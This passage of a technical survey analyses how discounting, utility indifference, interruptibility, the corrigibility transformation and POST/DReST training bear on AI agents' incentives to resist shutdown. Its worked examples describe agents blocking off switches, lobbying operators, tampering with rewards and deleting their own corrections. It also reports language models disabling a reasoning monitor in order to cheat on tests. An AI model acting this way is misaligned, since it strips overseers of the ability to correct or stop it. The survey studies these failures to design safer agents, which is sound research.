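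The reversal goes the other way if the loss from resisting comes before the gain. An agent that must give up 5 units to resist and gains 8 units three steps later plans to resist, but complies when the time comes.

With constant discounting, the agent compares 5 with 8γ³ however far away the rewards are, so waiting doesn't change its preference. It resists if γ is below about 0.855 and complies if γ is higher. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) traces this to the way constant discounting combines delays. The weight for a ten-step delay equals the weight for four steps times the weight for six, which is not true of hyperbolic weights.

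*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a general test for whether a discounting scheme can cause reversals. The test compares the weights an agent gives to future dates now with the weights it will give to the same dates later. If the later weights are the current ones multiplied by a constant, the agent will keep to its plans in every environment. Otherwise, it will change them in some environment.

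| Scheme | What the agent counts | Can plans reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discounting | All future rewards, with weights that fall by a factor of γ per step | No |
| Fixed lifetime | Rewards up to a fixed date | No |
| Moving window | Rewards in the next H steps | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | All future rewards, with weights such as 1/(1+t) | Yes |

If weights depend only on how far away a reward is, constant discounting is the only scheme that passes the test. A fixed lifetime also passes, because its end date doesn't move as the agent gets older. An episode limit therefore doesn't cause reversals within the episode, but a window that moves forward with the agent can.

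Lattimore and Hutter describe a case where an agent with a moving window never collects any reward. The agent looks two steps ahead and can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 on the next step, 3/4 on the one after that, and so on. At each step it waits for the slightly larger reward on the next step. If the reward were for a shutdown that improved with preparation, this agent would prepare forever, as an undiscounted agent would, while always intending to shut down on the next step.

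*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker with a similar problem. Quitting is unpleasant at the time, but never quitting leads to a painful death later. The smoker always plans to quit later and never does.

An agent that foresees its own reversals may try to prevent them. Ten steps before the choice in the first example, a hyperbolic agent would give up to 0.12 units to commit itself to complying. In the second example, it would give up the same amount to commit itself to resisting, perhaps by disabling the switch in advance. An agent with constant discounting doesn't have this reason to bind its later choices.

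Alternatively, the agent could treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a plan exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be more than one. In their moving-window example, one such plan collects a reward of 1/2 at once and another collects 2/3 on the next step. They also prove that small differences between the current and later weights cause only small losses, so rounding errors in γ are not a serious problem.

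### Objections and replies

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, warns that training an agent on short-term reward (myopic training) doesn't guarantee that the agent itself will think short-term (myopic cognition). For example, language models trained to predict one token at a time still produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes an incentive to plan multi-step reward hacks, and that an agent might still plan them because of goals it learned in some other way.

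An agent that cares only about the present might still act as if it were patient. In an example from the post, pressing a button (unrelated to shutdown) gives the agent 1 unit now and takes away 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But it might reason that its earlier selves thought the same way, so if it presses, they probably did too, and it starts this episode 10 units down. It would then expect to end up 9 units better off by not pressing. The same reasoning could lead it to hide bad behaviour now for the benefit of later copies.

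One commenter on the post replies that standard training methods would teach a reward-seeking agent to press the button, provided it met similar situations in training. The commenter adds that this might fail if developers selected whole policies by their overall results. A company that runs a new copy of an agent every day and keeps the version with the best yearly results might therefore end up with agents that help their successors.

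An impatient agent gives little weight to delayed harm, which leads it to ignore warnings and also affects its ordinary work. Suppose a shortcut gains it 1 unit now and causes 1,000 units of damage later. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the shortcut if the damage is at least 66 steps away, while one with γ = 0.99 takes it only if the damage is at least 688 steps away. With MONA, an overseer can withhold approval from the shortcut, but only if the overseer foresees the damage.

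Shortening an agent's horizon can also make it more dangerous before it makes it safer. An agent with good goals may start to use up resources for quick gains. It becomes less of a threat only when its horizon is too short for it to do much damage. How short that is depends on its abilities, and a very capable system might do much damage in only a few hours. Defenders of short horizons can reply that large schemes, such as gaining power to use later, usually take time to pay off, though this argument is weaker for agents that work quickly.

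Developers may also prefer patient agents because their customers want results that take months, such as a profitable year. That would confirm Thornley's worry about agents that are useful but not safe. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, almost by definition. They doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and top players first thought was a blunder, because an overseer would not have seen in advance that it was brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, which they thought could do only limited damage.

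MONA need not make an agent much less useful, however. If the approval reflects an expert's estimates of long-run value, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent wrote better programs than the ordinary agent because the measured reward was a poor guide to quality. MONA is least attractive to developers where results are easy to measure, as in Go, because a patient agent can learn from those results directly.

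## Compensating an agent so that it is indifferent to shutdown

A designer can leave an agent's discount factor unchanged and compensate the agent for the reward it would lose by shutting down. If shutting down gives the agent exactly the value it would have expected from continuing, it gains nothing by preventing or causing shutdown. This approach is called utility indifference.

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it turns on people. The threat may not help, because the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore imagines an AI that is indifferent to being destroyed and so has no reason to interfere. An article of the same name on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, describes the aim as joining two goals with a switch. The AI should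 want to keep the switch working but not want to prevent or cause its use.

### How large the payment must be

If the parcel robot earns 1 per step and being off is otherwise worth 0, staying on is worth 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the payment for shutting down must therefore be 100. A robot that works for n steps, shuts down and then receives a payment of C has a total value of

1/(1−γ) + γ^n (C − 1/(1−γ))

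When C equals 1/(1−γ), the term in brackets is 0, so the value no longer depends on n. Shutdown now, shutdown in a thousand steps and no shutdown all have the same value. The robot also wouldn't give up anything to remove a shutdown hazard.

A designer who fixes the payment in advance has to know the robot's γ. The table shows what happens if the true value is 0.99.

| γ the designer assumes | Payment | The robot's gain from shutdown |
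|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | −50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 100 |

With compensation of 50, the robot would give up to 50 units to block its switch, and with 200, it would give up to 100 to get itself switched off. Small errors in the estimated discount factor matter more when the agent is more patient. If a robot has γ = 0.999 and its designer assumes 0.9989, the designer sets the compensation at 909 instead of 1,000, and the robot would still give up to 91 units to resist shutdown.

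The payment must also change as the agent's prospects change. In the earlier example of a project with 20 steps of work before a reward of 100, an agent with γ = 0.99 values continuing at 64 at the start and 98 one step before the end. If the payment were fixed at 81, the agent would seek shutdown early in the project and resist it late in the project.

The designer can avoid this problem by spreading the compensation over every step the agent is off. If the parcel robot receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it is off, its rewards are the same whether it is on or off, so it is indifferent at every γ. If the rewards for working vary from step to step, the designer would have to predict what the agent would have received on each step, which depends on its plan and so, indirectly, on γ. Per-step compensation also has no effect on a learner whose software sets the value of the off state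 to zero.

The agent can instead calculate the compensation when someone presses the button, using its own estimate of the value of continuing. The compensation then adjusts to γ, from 10 at γ = 0.9 to 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A 5% error in the estimate still leaves an incentive to seek or resist shutdown, worth 0.5 units at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.999. The estimate must also use the discount factor that guides the agent's choices. If engineers train the value estimate with γ = 0.99 but the agent acts as though γ were 0.995, the compensation is 100 units too small.

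Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows the effects of compensating an agent too little and too much in a simulated car factory. An agent with γ = 0.9 runs the factory for 25 steps, and on each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car earns 1. People press the button after the sixth step if the agent doesn't lobby them, but the agent can build one fewer petrol car on a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

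Holtman varied how much an electric car was worth to the agent after the button press. At values of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, the agent lobbied to delay the press. At 2, the value of a petrol car before the press, it did not lobby, and at 2.5 or more it lobbied for an earlier press.

### Bets on the button

Soares and colleagues tried to build the compensation into an agent's goal. They set five criteria for the goal: the agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not try to prevent the press, not try to cause it, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

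Let U_N be the agent's payoff from its normal goal and U_S its payoff from shutting down. The agent takes an action a, and then people press the button or don't. If they press it, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E[U_N | no press, a] is the normal payoff the agent expects from action a if nobody presses the button. If the chance of a press is p, the agent's expected payoff is

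(1−p) E[U_N | no press, a] + p (E[U_S | press, a] + correction) = E[U_N | no press, a]

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. But it judges each action only by the cases in which nobody presses the button, and it can influence which cases those are. For example, it could bet on a coin flip and build an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. The agent wins in every case without a press, so it values the bet as though winning were certain.

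Holtman tested this bet in the car factory. Winning doubled a step's output to 20 cars, while losing produced none and triggered the arm. An agent without a correction took the bet only when the chance of winning was 70%, the highest of the five values tested. With the correction from Soares and colleagues, it took the bet even at 30%.

The formula also breaks down if the agent is certain that people will press the button, because the case with no press then has probability zero. Dropping the two conditions avoids this problem but gives the agent an unintended bonus at the press, because the calculation replays the last step before it. Nine petrol cars built on that step earn 2 each under the normal goal and −2 each under the other, so the bonus is 9 × 4 = 36.

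Discounting makes the agent want this bonus early, and Holtman found that agents with strong lobbying power lobbied for an earlier press. At γ = 0.9, getting 36 one step sooner is worth up to 3.6, which is more than the one petrol car, worth 2, that the agent gives up to lobby. At γ = 0.99, it is worth at most 0.36, so an agent that could move the press by only one step would not lobby.

### Holtman's design

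Holtman calculates the correction from the moment the button is pressed, so it no longer depends on the step before. The correction is V_N − V_S, where V_N is the value the agent would have had with its normal goal and V_S is the value it can still earn by behaving as the button requires. If these are 100 and 30, the correction is 70, and the agent ends up with 100 whether or not the button is pressed. In the factory, this agent did not lobby at any of the strengths tested.

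The agent still took the bet with the arm when its chance of winning was 50% or more. It considered only the odds, and building the arm used none of its resources. The design therefore relies on making interference take a lot of resources. For example, the agent might need a steady supply of signed permission messages from an operations centre, and people could "press" the button by no longer sending them. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key, and an agent that is indifferent to the press has no reason to spend resources on that.

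Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal goal before the press, and exactly like one with the shutdown goal afterwards. The proof has three assumptions:

- The agent's best actions leave its reward function intact, so nothing in its environment can force or bribe it to change.
- The rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent has stored.
- The physics of the environment doesn't depend on that either.

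The proof holds for any discount factor γ above 0 and up to 1, but the model doesn't include changes to γ over time, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that keeps its reward function but becomes more or less patient.

Without the assumption about physics, the design fails because the agent can raise its payment by lowering V_S, which the formula subtracts. To do so, it builds a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected an agent with only the shutdown goal stored. The device never goes off, because the agent has the combined goal stored, but it lowers V_S in the calculation. The Arbital article on *utility indifference* warns against this kind of subtraction with the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". A revised version of Holtman's design removes the incentive and requires only the assumption that the agent preserves its reward function.

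That assumption can fail too. In one simulation, the agent agreed to delete its own correction in return for six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it required more than 5,000 cars. But a fixed penalty deters a patient agent less. An offer of 20 extra units per step forever is worth 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.999, which is twice the penalty.

Indifference also removes the agent's reasons to prepare for shutdown. Holtman's agent would not give up one car to prevent a fault that would later leave it unable to build electric cars. It also upgraded the petrol line on the last step before the button press, although it knew it would never use the upgrade. More patient agents waste more in this way. To earn 1 extra unit of reward on every later step, an agent that plans as though no press will come would give up as many as 9 units at γ = 0.9 and 99 at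 γ = 0.99.

A heavy penalty for letting V_S fall below a minimum made the agent prevent the fault. When the agent received only 90% of the correction, it no longer built a second petrol line that nobody could stop, but the missing 10% gave it a weak motive to lobby for delay.

### Routes that avoid the button

An agent may also avoid situations where people can press the button. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies this in a game of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an AI system tries to learn what a person wants. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the system's reward function makes a dangerous route look best. In half of those cases the person loses 50 on that route, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

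If the system must obey a shutdown command at one point on the route, the human can gain 0.9 on average. Carey then adds a detour around that point and, if the system is shut down there, gives it the reward it would have expected from continuing. This compensation makes the system indifferent to shutdown once it reaches that point, but not to whether it goes there. It takes the normal route and allows the shutdown if the detour would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the detour if that would slightly increase its reward.

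Carey thinks a small gain from dismantling the shutdown mechanism is just as realistic as a small loss, since the system might find another use for the mechanism's resources. Making the reward for shutdown much larger doesn't help, because then even a correctly programmed system shuts down instead of working.

Discounting affects how large the gain from the detour must be for the agent to take it. If the detour delays a prize that is currently worth 100 by one step, the delay reduces the prize's value by 10 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. Delay therefore does little to discourage a patient agent from taking detours.

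The designer could base the payment on what the agent would get by avoiding the button altogether. Carey objects that an agent kept exactly indifferent has no definite best action. It could let a person break every tie, but then it would defer to that person whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### Interruptions that a learner ignores

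A designer can also choose a learning rule that ignores interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong did in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). *Corrigibility Transformation* describes their proposal as a policy, rather than a new reward function, under which the agent pursues its original goal unless it receives a signal to shut down.

Q-learning can make an agent indifferent to interruption. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor and then move forward to collect a prize of 10, but an operator overrides 90% of its forward moves and makes it wait a step. Q-learning values entering the corridor at the discount factor γ times the value of the best action there, even if the operator usually blocks that action. At γ = 0.9, this is 9. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the robot takes next. If that includes the forced waiting, Sarsa values entering at 4.7. If the robot also has a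 safe alternative worth 7, it enters the corridor under Q-learning but stays out under Sarsa.

Q-learning ignores the interruptions only in the limit, after it has learned accurate values. The standard guarantee that it converges to accurate values requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who overrode every forward move would prevent the robot from learning what moving forward does. The guarantee also requires a γ below 1, and learning slows as γ approaches 1. Whether Q-learning ignores the interruptions also depends on how the software records an override, as the off-switch gridworld showed.

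The guarantee needs continued experience, which permanent shutdown ends. If the robot's records show that an action leads to an off state worth 0, Q-learning will lower its estimate of that action's value, as it would for any other bad outcome. A robot that earns 1 per step loses at most 10 units from a ten-step pause, however patient it is, but its loss from permanent shutdown grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that safe interruptibility requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. An agent that knows it has an off switch doesn't meet that requirement.

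### Changing both the reward and γ

*Corrigibility Transformation* defines a goal as a reward function and a discount factor, and changes both. As in the gridworld experiment described earlier, the agent's γ becomes 0, and its reward for an action becomes the long-run value that action would have if the agent rejected shutdown, plus a small bonus for accepting. The method also lets the agent reject a shutdown request without penalty, so it has no reason to give up reward to prevent one.

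Suppose a direct route reaches a prize of 32 in 8 steps, with a 90% chance of a shutdown request along the way. A 12-step detour passes a button that blocks such requests. The table gives the value of each choice if the original goal has γ = 0.95 and the bonus is 1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, reject shutdown | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Direct, accept shutdown | 2.1 | 22.2 |
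| Detour, reject shutdown | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 17.3 | 18.3 |

Under the original goal, the agent prefers to go straight to the prize and refuse to shut down. Under the transformed goal, it prefers the same route but accepts shutdown.

The γ used to calculate long-run value can be any number below 1. Accepting and rejecting have the same calculated value for a given route, so any positive bonus for either one makes the agent prefer it. The size of the bonus therefore doesn't depend on γ, unlike the compensation for the parcel robot.

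The paper proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid updates and that, until a request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. The proof covers agents whose original goal doesn't include preserving that goal for its own sake. It also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

Another theorem covers requests that interrupt an action partway through. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, its goal can be neutral about such interruptions only if γ is 0, which makes the agent completely myopic, and the reward depends on the action chosen rather than its outcome.

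The γ inside the calculation still affects whether the agent takes the detour. In the table, the agent avoids it because four extra steps reduce the prize's value by 3.9. With γ = 0.999, they would reduce it by only 0.13, so even a small benefit along the way could make the detour attractive. The paper advises designers to ensure that the agent always loses some value by blocking a request.

To stop the agent from building other agents that resist updates, the method adds a penalty larger than the greatest difference between any two long-run values. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, a penalty of 100 is always enough with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but a penalty of 1,000 may be needed with γ = 0.999.

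The agent's own γ must also be very close to 0. For the parcel robot, the transformed reward is about 100 on every step, because each reward already includes the long-run value at γ = 0.99. If training left the agent with a γ of 0.01 instead of 0, it would accept permanent shutdown only for a bonus above about 1. At a γ of 0.1, the bonus would have to exceed 12.5. The paper suggests that myopia is a reasonable default for a trained network and that long-term goals need a training signal, but myopic training does not guarantee a myopic agent.

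In the gridworld experiment, long-run value was calculated with γ = 0.95, the prize was 32 and the bonus was 8. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one test environment and 92% in the other. This was about as often as possible, since shutdown requests arrived 90% of the time. Agents trained in other ways accepted shutdown in fewer than 10% of runs.

In a second experiment, agents gathered fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered a request to stop picking any unripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the request 95% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Adding a large bonus to the ordinary reward worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

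In a third experiment, three language models took programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. But the prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling" it, so the models may have been following that instruction.

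### A single discounted reward or five ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that changing the reward function is not enough if the agent still maximizes a single discounted sum. It proves that for γ strictly between 0 and 1, no single reward function can meet all five criteria from Soares and colleagues in every environment with these features:

- an off action that leads to a reward of 0 forever;
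- a tampering action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
- disastrous states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive.

The agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It also tampers with its rewards, because the constant reward it gets by tampering is worth more than any plan without tampering. If it can reach a high enough reward by going through a disastrous state, it does so.

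This result doesn't conflict with the corrigibility transformation, which sets γ to 0. It also doesn't refute utility indifference, because the result fixes the value of being off at 0, which rules out compensation. The tampering argument applies to agents that count the replaced reward as a real gain. Holtman's agent would not count it as one, because it judges the future by its current reward function.

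The proof also assumes that the higher reward starts on the step when the agent tampers. If the agent earned nothing on that step and the higher reward started on the next, a reward just over twice the ordinary maximum would be certain to tempt the agent only if γ were at least 0.5.

The paper instead gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. It combines them in a weighted sum, and the weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. For a single decision, the paper proves that suitable weights make the agent corrigible, and this result does not depend on γ.

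Over many decisions, the agent might act unsafely now to earn more safety points later. The top objective gives 1 point for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it. Suppose the operators would switch the agent off if it waited now, but would never do so later. Acting without approval scores 2 points less than waiting on the current step, but the agent then earns 1 point on every later step, worth γ/(1−γ) in total. On this objective alone, disobeying is better if γ is above 2/3. Raising the weight on obedience doesn't help, because it multiplies the loss and the gain by the same factor.

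The theorem for many decisions deals with this by requiring each safety margin, the gain from correcting one unsafe choice, to be larger than

E = 2Bγ/(1−γ)

where B is the largest total reward possible on one step. The paper states that a suitable choice of weights can achieve this for γ up to 1/3 in the best case. But it adjusts the weights one at a time, and each weight also adds to B.

Together, the conditions are much stricter. The fourth weight must exceed E, so the second and third, which are larger, must too. The margin for the top objective then requires the first weight to be more than 2E. B is at least the sum of these four weights, so it is more than 5E. E is 2γ/(1−γ) times B, so 10γ/(1−γ) must be less than 1, and γ must therefore be below 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent's effective horizon is then at most 1.1 steps.

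For higher values of γ, the paper suggests clipping rewards (capping their size). If a designer caps the total reward on each step at b in either direction, one safe choice can gain the agent at most 2b. Once γ reaches 0.5, the possible loss on later steps is at least that large. An agent might still behave safely at a higher γ, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

A low γ also weakens the guarantee when the agent's planning or learned objectives contain small errors. The theorem allows for such errors, but its upper bound on the chance of failure grows with the number of decisions. With γ = 0.09 and ten decisions, this bound multiplies the error by nearly 3 billion. A violation on the tenth decision hardly changes the discounted total, so an agent that plans almost perfectly by that measure could still commit one.

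A designer could avoid this conflict by applying the four safety objectives one step at a time, with γ = 0, and using long-run value only for the task. The single-decision theorem would then apply at any task γ below 1, if the safety weights were large enough to outweigh the task's total discounted value.

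## Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

Designers could train an agent to have no preference between longer and shorter lifetimes, but still prefer to do better within a lifetime of any given length. This is an alternative to compensating the agent for shutting down. Such an agent could be as patient as its work requires without having a preference for running longer.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible lifetime of the agent, and two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. A POST agent

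1. has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories, and
2. lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always picks A when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

Suppose the parcel robot can sort 6 or 9 parcels if it runs for 10 steps, and 50 or 90 if it runs for 100. With POST, it always picks 9 over 6 and 90 over 50. It picks at random between a short run and a long one, even if the choice is between 6 parcels and 90.

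### A gap instead of a tie

No discount factor can produce this pattern. A discounted sum gives every lifetime a number. If the robot had no preference between the 6-parcel life and either long life, all three would have the same number, and the robot couldn't prefer 90 parcels to 50. POST therefore requires incomplete preferences, which violate the Completeness assumption of Thornley's Third Theorem.

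Under Completeness, an agent lacks a preference between two options only when it is exactly indifferent, and any improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains after at least some improvements to one option. In Thornley's example, a person picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still does so when the mint has chocolate chips, although they would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

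An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) would still choose at random between a short life and a long one if the utility of either changed by 1 unit or by 1,000. A person's lack of preference is more limited. Someone with no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream might prefer pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. Under utility indifference, even a small error in the compensating utility is enough to give the agent a preference about shutdown.

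Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to exploitation. The robot might swap a 90-parcel life for a 6-parcel one, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a 50-parcel life, which is worse than the one it started with. Some philosophers think agents would complete their preferences to avoid such trades. Thornley replies that an agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, and that it doesn't matter here whether philosophers would call this rational.

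### From lifetimes to lotteries

Outside a simple test, an agent rarely knows how long it will run. It chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to different run lengths. For example, it might have a 99% chance of running for a long time if it resists shutdown and a 1% chance if it allows shutdown.

Thornley argues that a POST agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because both options leave some chance of each possible run length. He calls such options same-length lotteries, and POST allows preferences between them. He expects competent agents to face only choices of this kind. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could ever raise it.

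The argument that the agent allows shutdown then needs several further conditions.

1. *The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.* Thornley derives this from POST and three other conditions, one of which rules out preferences that run in a circle.
2. *It won't pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between.* Suppose a shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.
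3. *It never picks an option if it prefers another one on offer.*
4. *Resisting shutdown costs it something.* For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good given each possible length, and better given at least one.

The first two conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality, that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between lifetimes of different lengths. Precisely, if one of two same-length lotteries is at least as good as the other given every length, and better given some length, the agent always chooses it. An earlier version of the proposal centered on a similar condition, Timestep Dominance. With the last two conditions added, the agent doesn't resist shutdown. By the same reasoning, it doesn't seek shutdown when that would mean giving up something it values.

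In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip now to raise its chance of running for a second step, in which it would make two.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down after 1 step | Paperclips if shut down after 2 steps | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

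An ordinary agent resists shutdown if γ is above 0.625. A neutral agent allows shutdown at every γ, because allowing it gives one more paperclip now, however long the agent runs.

The fourth condition can fail. For example, the agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley proposes installing several off switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

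The case is harder when surviving is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that resists shutdown and survives can expect 10 paperclips in total instead of 2. Resisting is then better if the agent runs for a long time but worse if it runs only briefly, so being neutral about how long it runs doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost nothing into resisting. In his example, such an attempt raises the agent's chance of reaching a second step from 10% to 10.01%.

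### What is left for γ to decide

Neutrality leaves many choices between early and late results undecided. Suppose an agent works to increase its user's bank balance. It can add $1 now, or invest and add $3 on the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes after one step, and the second may be better if shutdown comes after two.

Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, to settle such cases. The agent works out an option's expected utility given each possible run length, adds these up, and chooses the option with the highest total. It ignores how its choice changes the chance of each length. The derivation requires ordinary expected-utility preferences within each length, transitivity, and a weak condition on how the agent treats mixtures of lotteries. Training must fix how much a dollar in a shorter run counts compared with a dollar in a longer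 one.

If they count equally, taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3γ, so the agent invests if γ is above 2/3. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that designers can use γ in the usual way to make the agent prefer finishing tasks sooner. A designer can therefore raise γ to get more investment, or lower it to get faster results, without giving the agent a reason to give up reward to run longer.

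The weights that training gives to different run lengths also affect how patient the agent seems. In Thornley's example, the agent has a 99% chance of reaching the second step. If training gives the longer run 99% of the weight and the shorter run 1%, the agent invests when γ is above about 0.34.

If the weights match a constant chance p of shutdown at each step, the neutral agent plans as an ordinary agent facing that chance would, except that it would give up nothing to remove the chance of shutdown. A neutral agent acts as if it can't change its chance of stopping, so that chance is equivalent to discounting even when the agent could change it.

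Neutral agents can also plan for a realistic chance of shutdown, unlike Holtman's agent, which planned as though the shutdown button would not be pressed. However, training fixes the weights, so an agent that learns it will probably be switched off on the next step still plans with the old weights.

### Paying less for repetition

To train POST, designers need an agent that chooses at random how long to run and then does as well as it can in that time. The reward scheme DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) trains this behavior by giving less reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length.

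The agent plays a series of short episodes that look identical to it, and it can't remember the earlier ones. In episode i, a coin of value c gives a reward of

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which the agent chose the same length as in the current one, and k is the number of lengths available. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the largest discounted value of coins available at the chosen length, gives a perfect short episode and a perfect long one the same starting value.

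Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can. The table shows one possible run.

| Episode | Length chosen | N | Reward | Reward for choosing the other length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Short | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Long | 0 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Short | 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

This run earns 4.01 in total. Choosing the short length every time would earn 3.70, and alternating would earn 4.11. But the agent can't alternate, because it doesn't know which episode it is in, so the best it can do is choose at random each time, with equal odds. Over 64 episodes, choosing at random earns about 67 on average, and always choosing the same length earns about 19. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward over a series of more than one episode chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much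 as possible at each length.

λ discounts repeated choices across episodes and has nothing to do with patience. An agent that takes longer to reach a coin loses value through γ but not through λ. Because m already accounts for γ, raising γ doesn't make a perfect long episode more attractive than a perfect short one.

DReST has a practical advantage over training an agent not to tamper with its off switch. Developers can easily see how long an episode lasted, whereas it may be hard to tell whether an action manipulated somebody.

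### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that store a separate choice for each situation. In their main gridworld, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. They compared ten DReST agents with ten default agents, whose reward was each coin's face value. They trained each agent for 131,072 episodes with γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9.

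They used two measures:

- *Usefulness* is the average share of the available discounted coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that collects everything available scores 1.
- *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the chance of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0.

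The DReST agents scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, compared with 0.199 and 0.936 for the default agents. An agent with a neutrality score of 0.199 chooses one length about 97% of the time. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time and then went for the best coin they could reach. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents.

In a second test, the researchers stopped dividing by m, since designers may not know the best possible result in a real task. They set γ to 1 and kept λ at 0.9. The coin at one length was worth 1, and the other coin's value ranged from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, and a lower λ would widen that range. An agent with a score of 0.5 can still choose one length 89% of the time, but DReST tolerates much larger errors than utility indifference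 does.

### Neural networks and a language model

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with new layouts. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of a gridworld and tested it on 1,000 more with larger coin values. The table gives test results averaged over five training runs.

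| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

In one set of 1,000 test questions, the DReST language model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. The default model always chose the long one. The DReST model took much longer to reach full usefulness, although the networks in the gridworlds did not.

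The researchers were surprised that the DReST networks scored higher on usefulness. Default agents did better on the gridworlds used in training but worse on new ones, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that the DReST agents' random choices helped prevent overfitting. The usefulness measure may also have raised their scores. It compares an agent's result only with the best result at the episode length it chose, and DReST agents spend more of their time in short episodes, where the best route may be easier to find.

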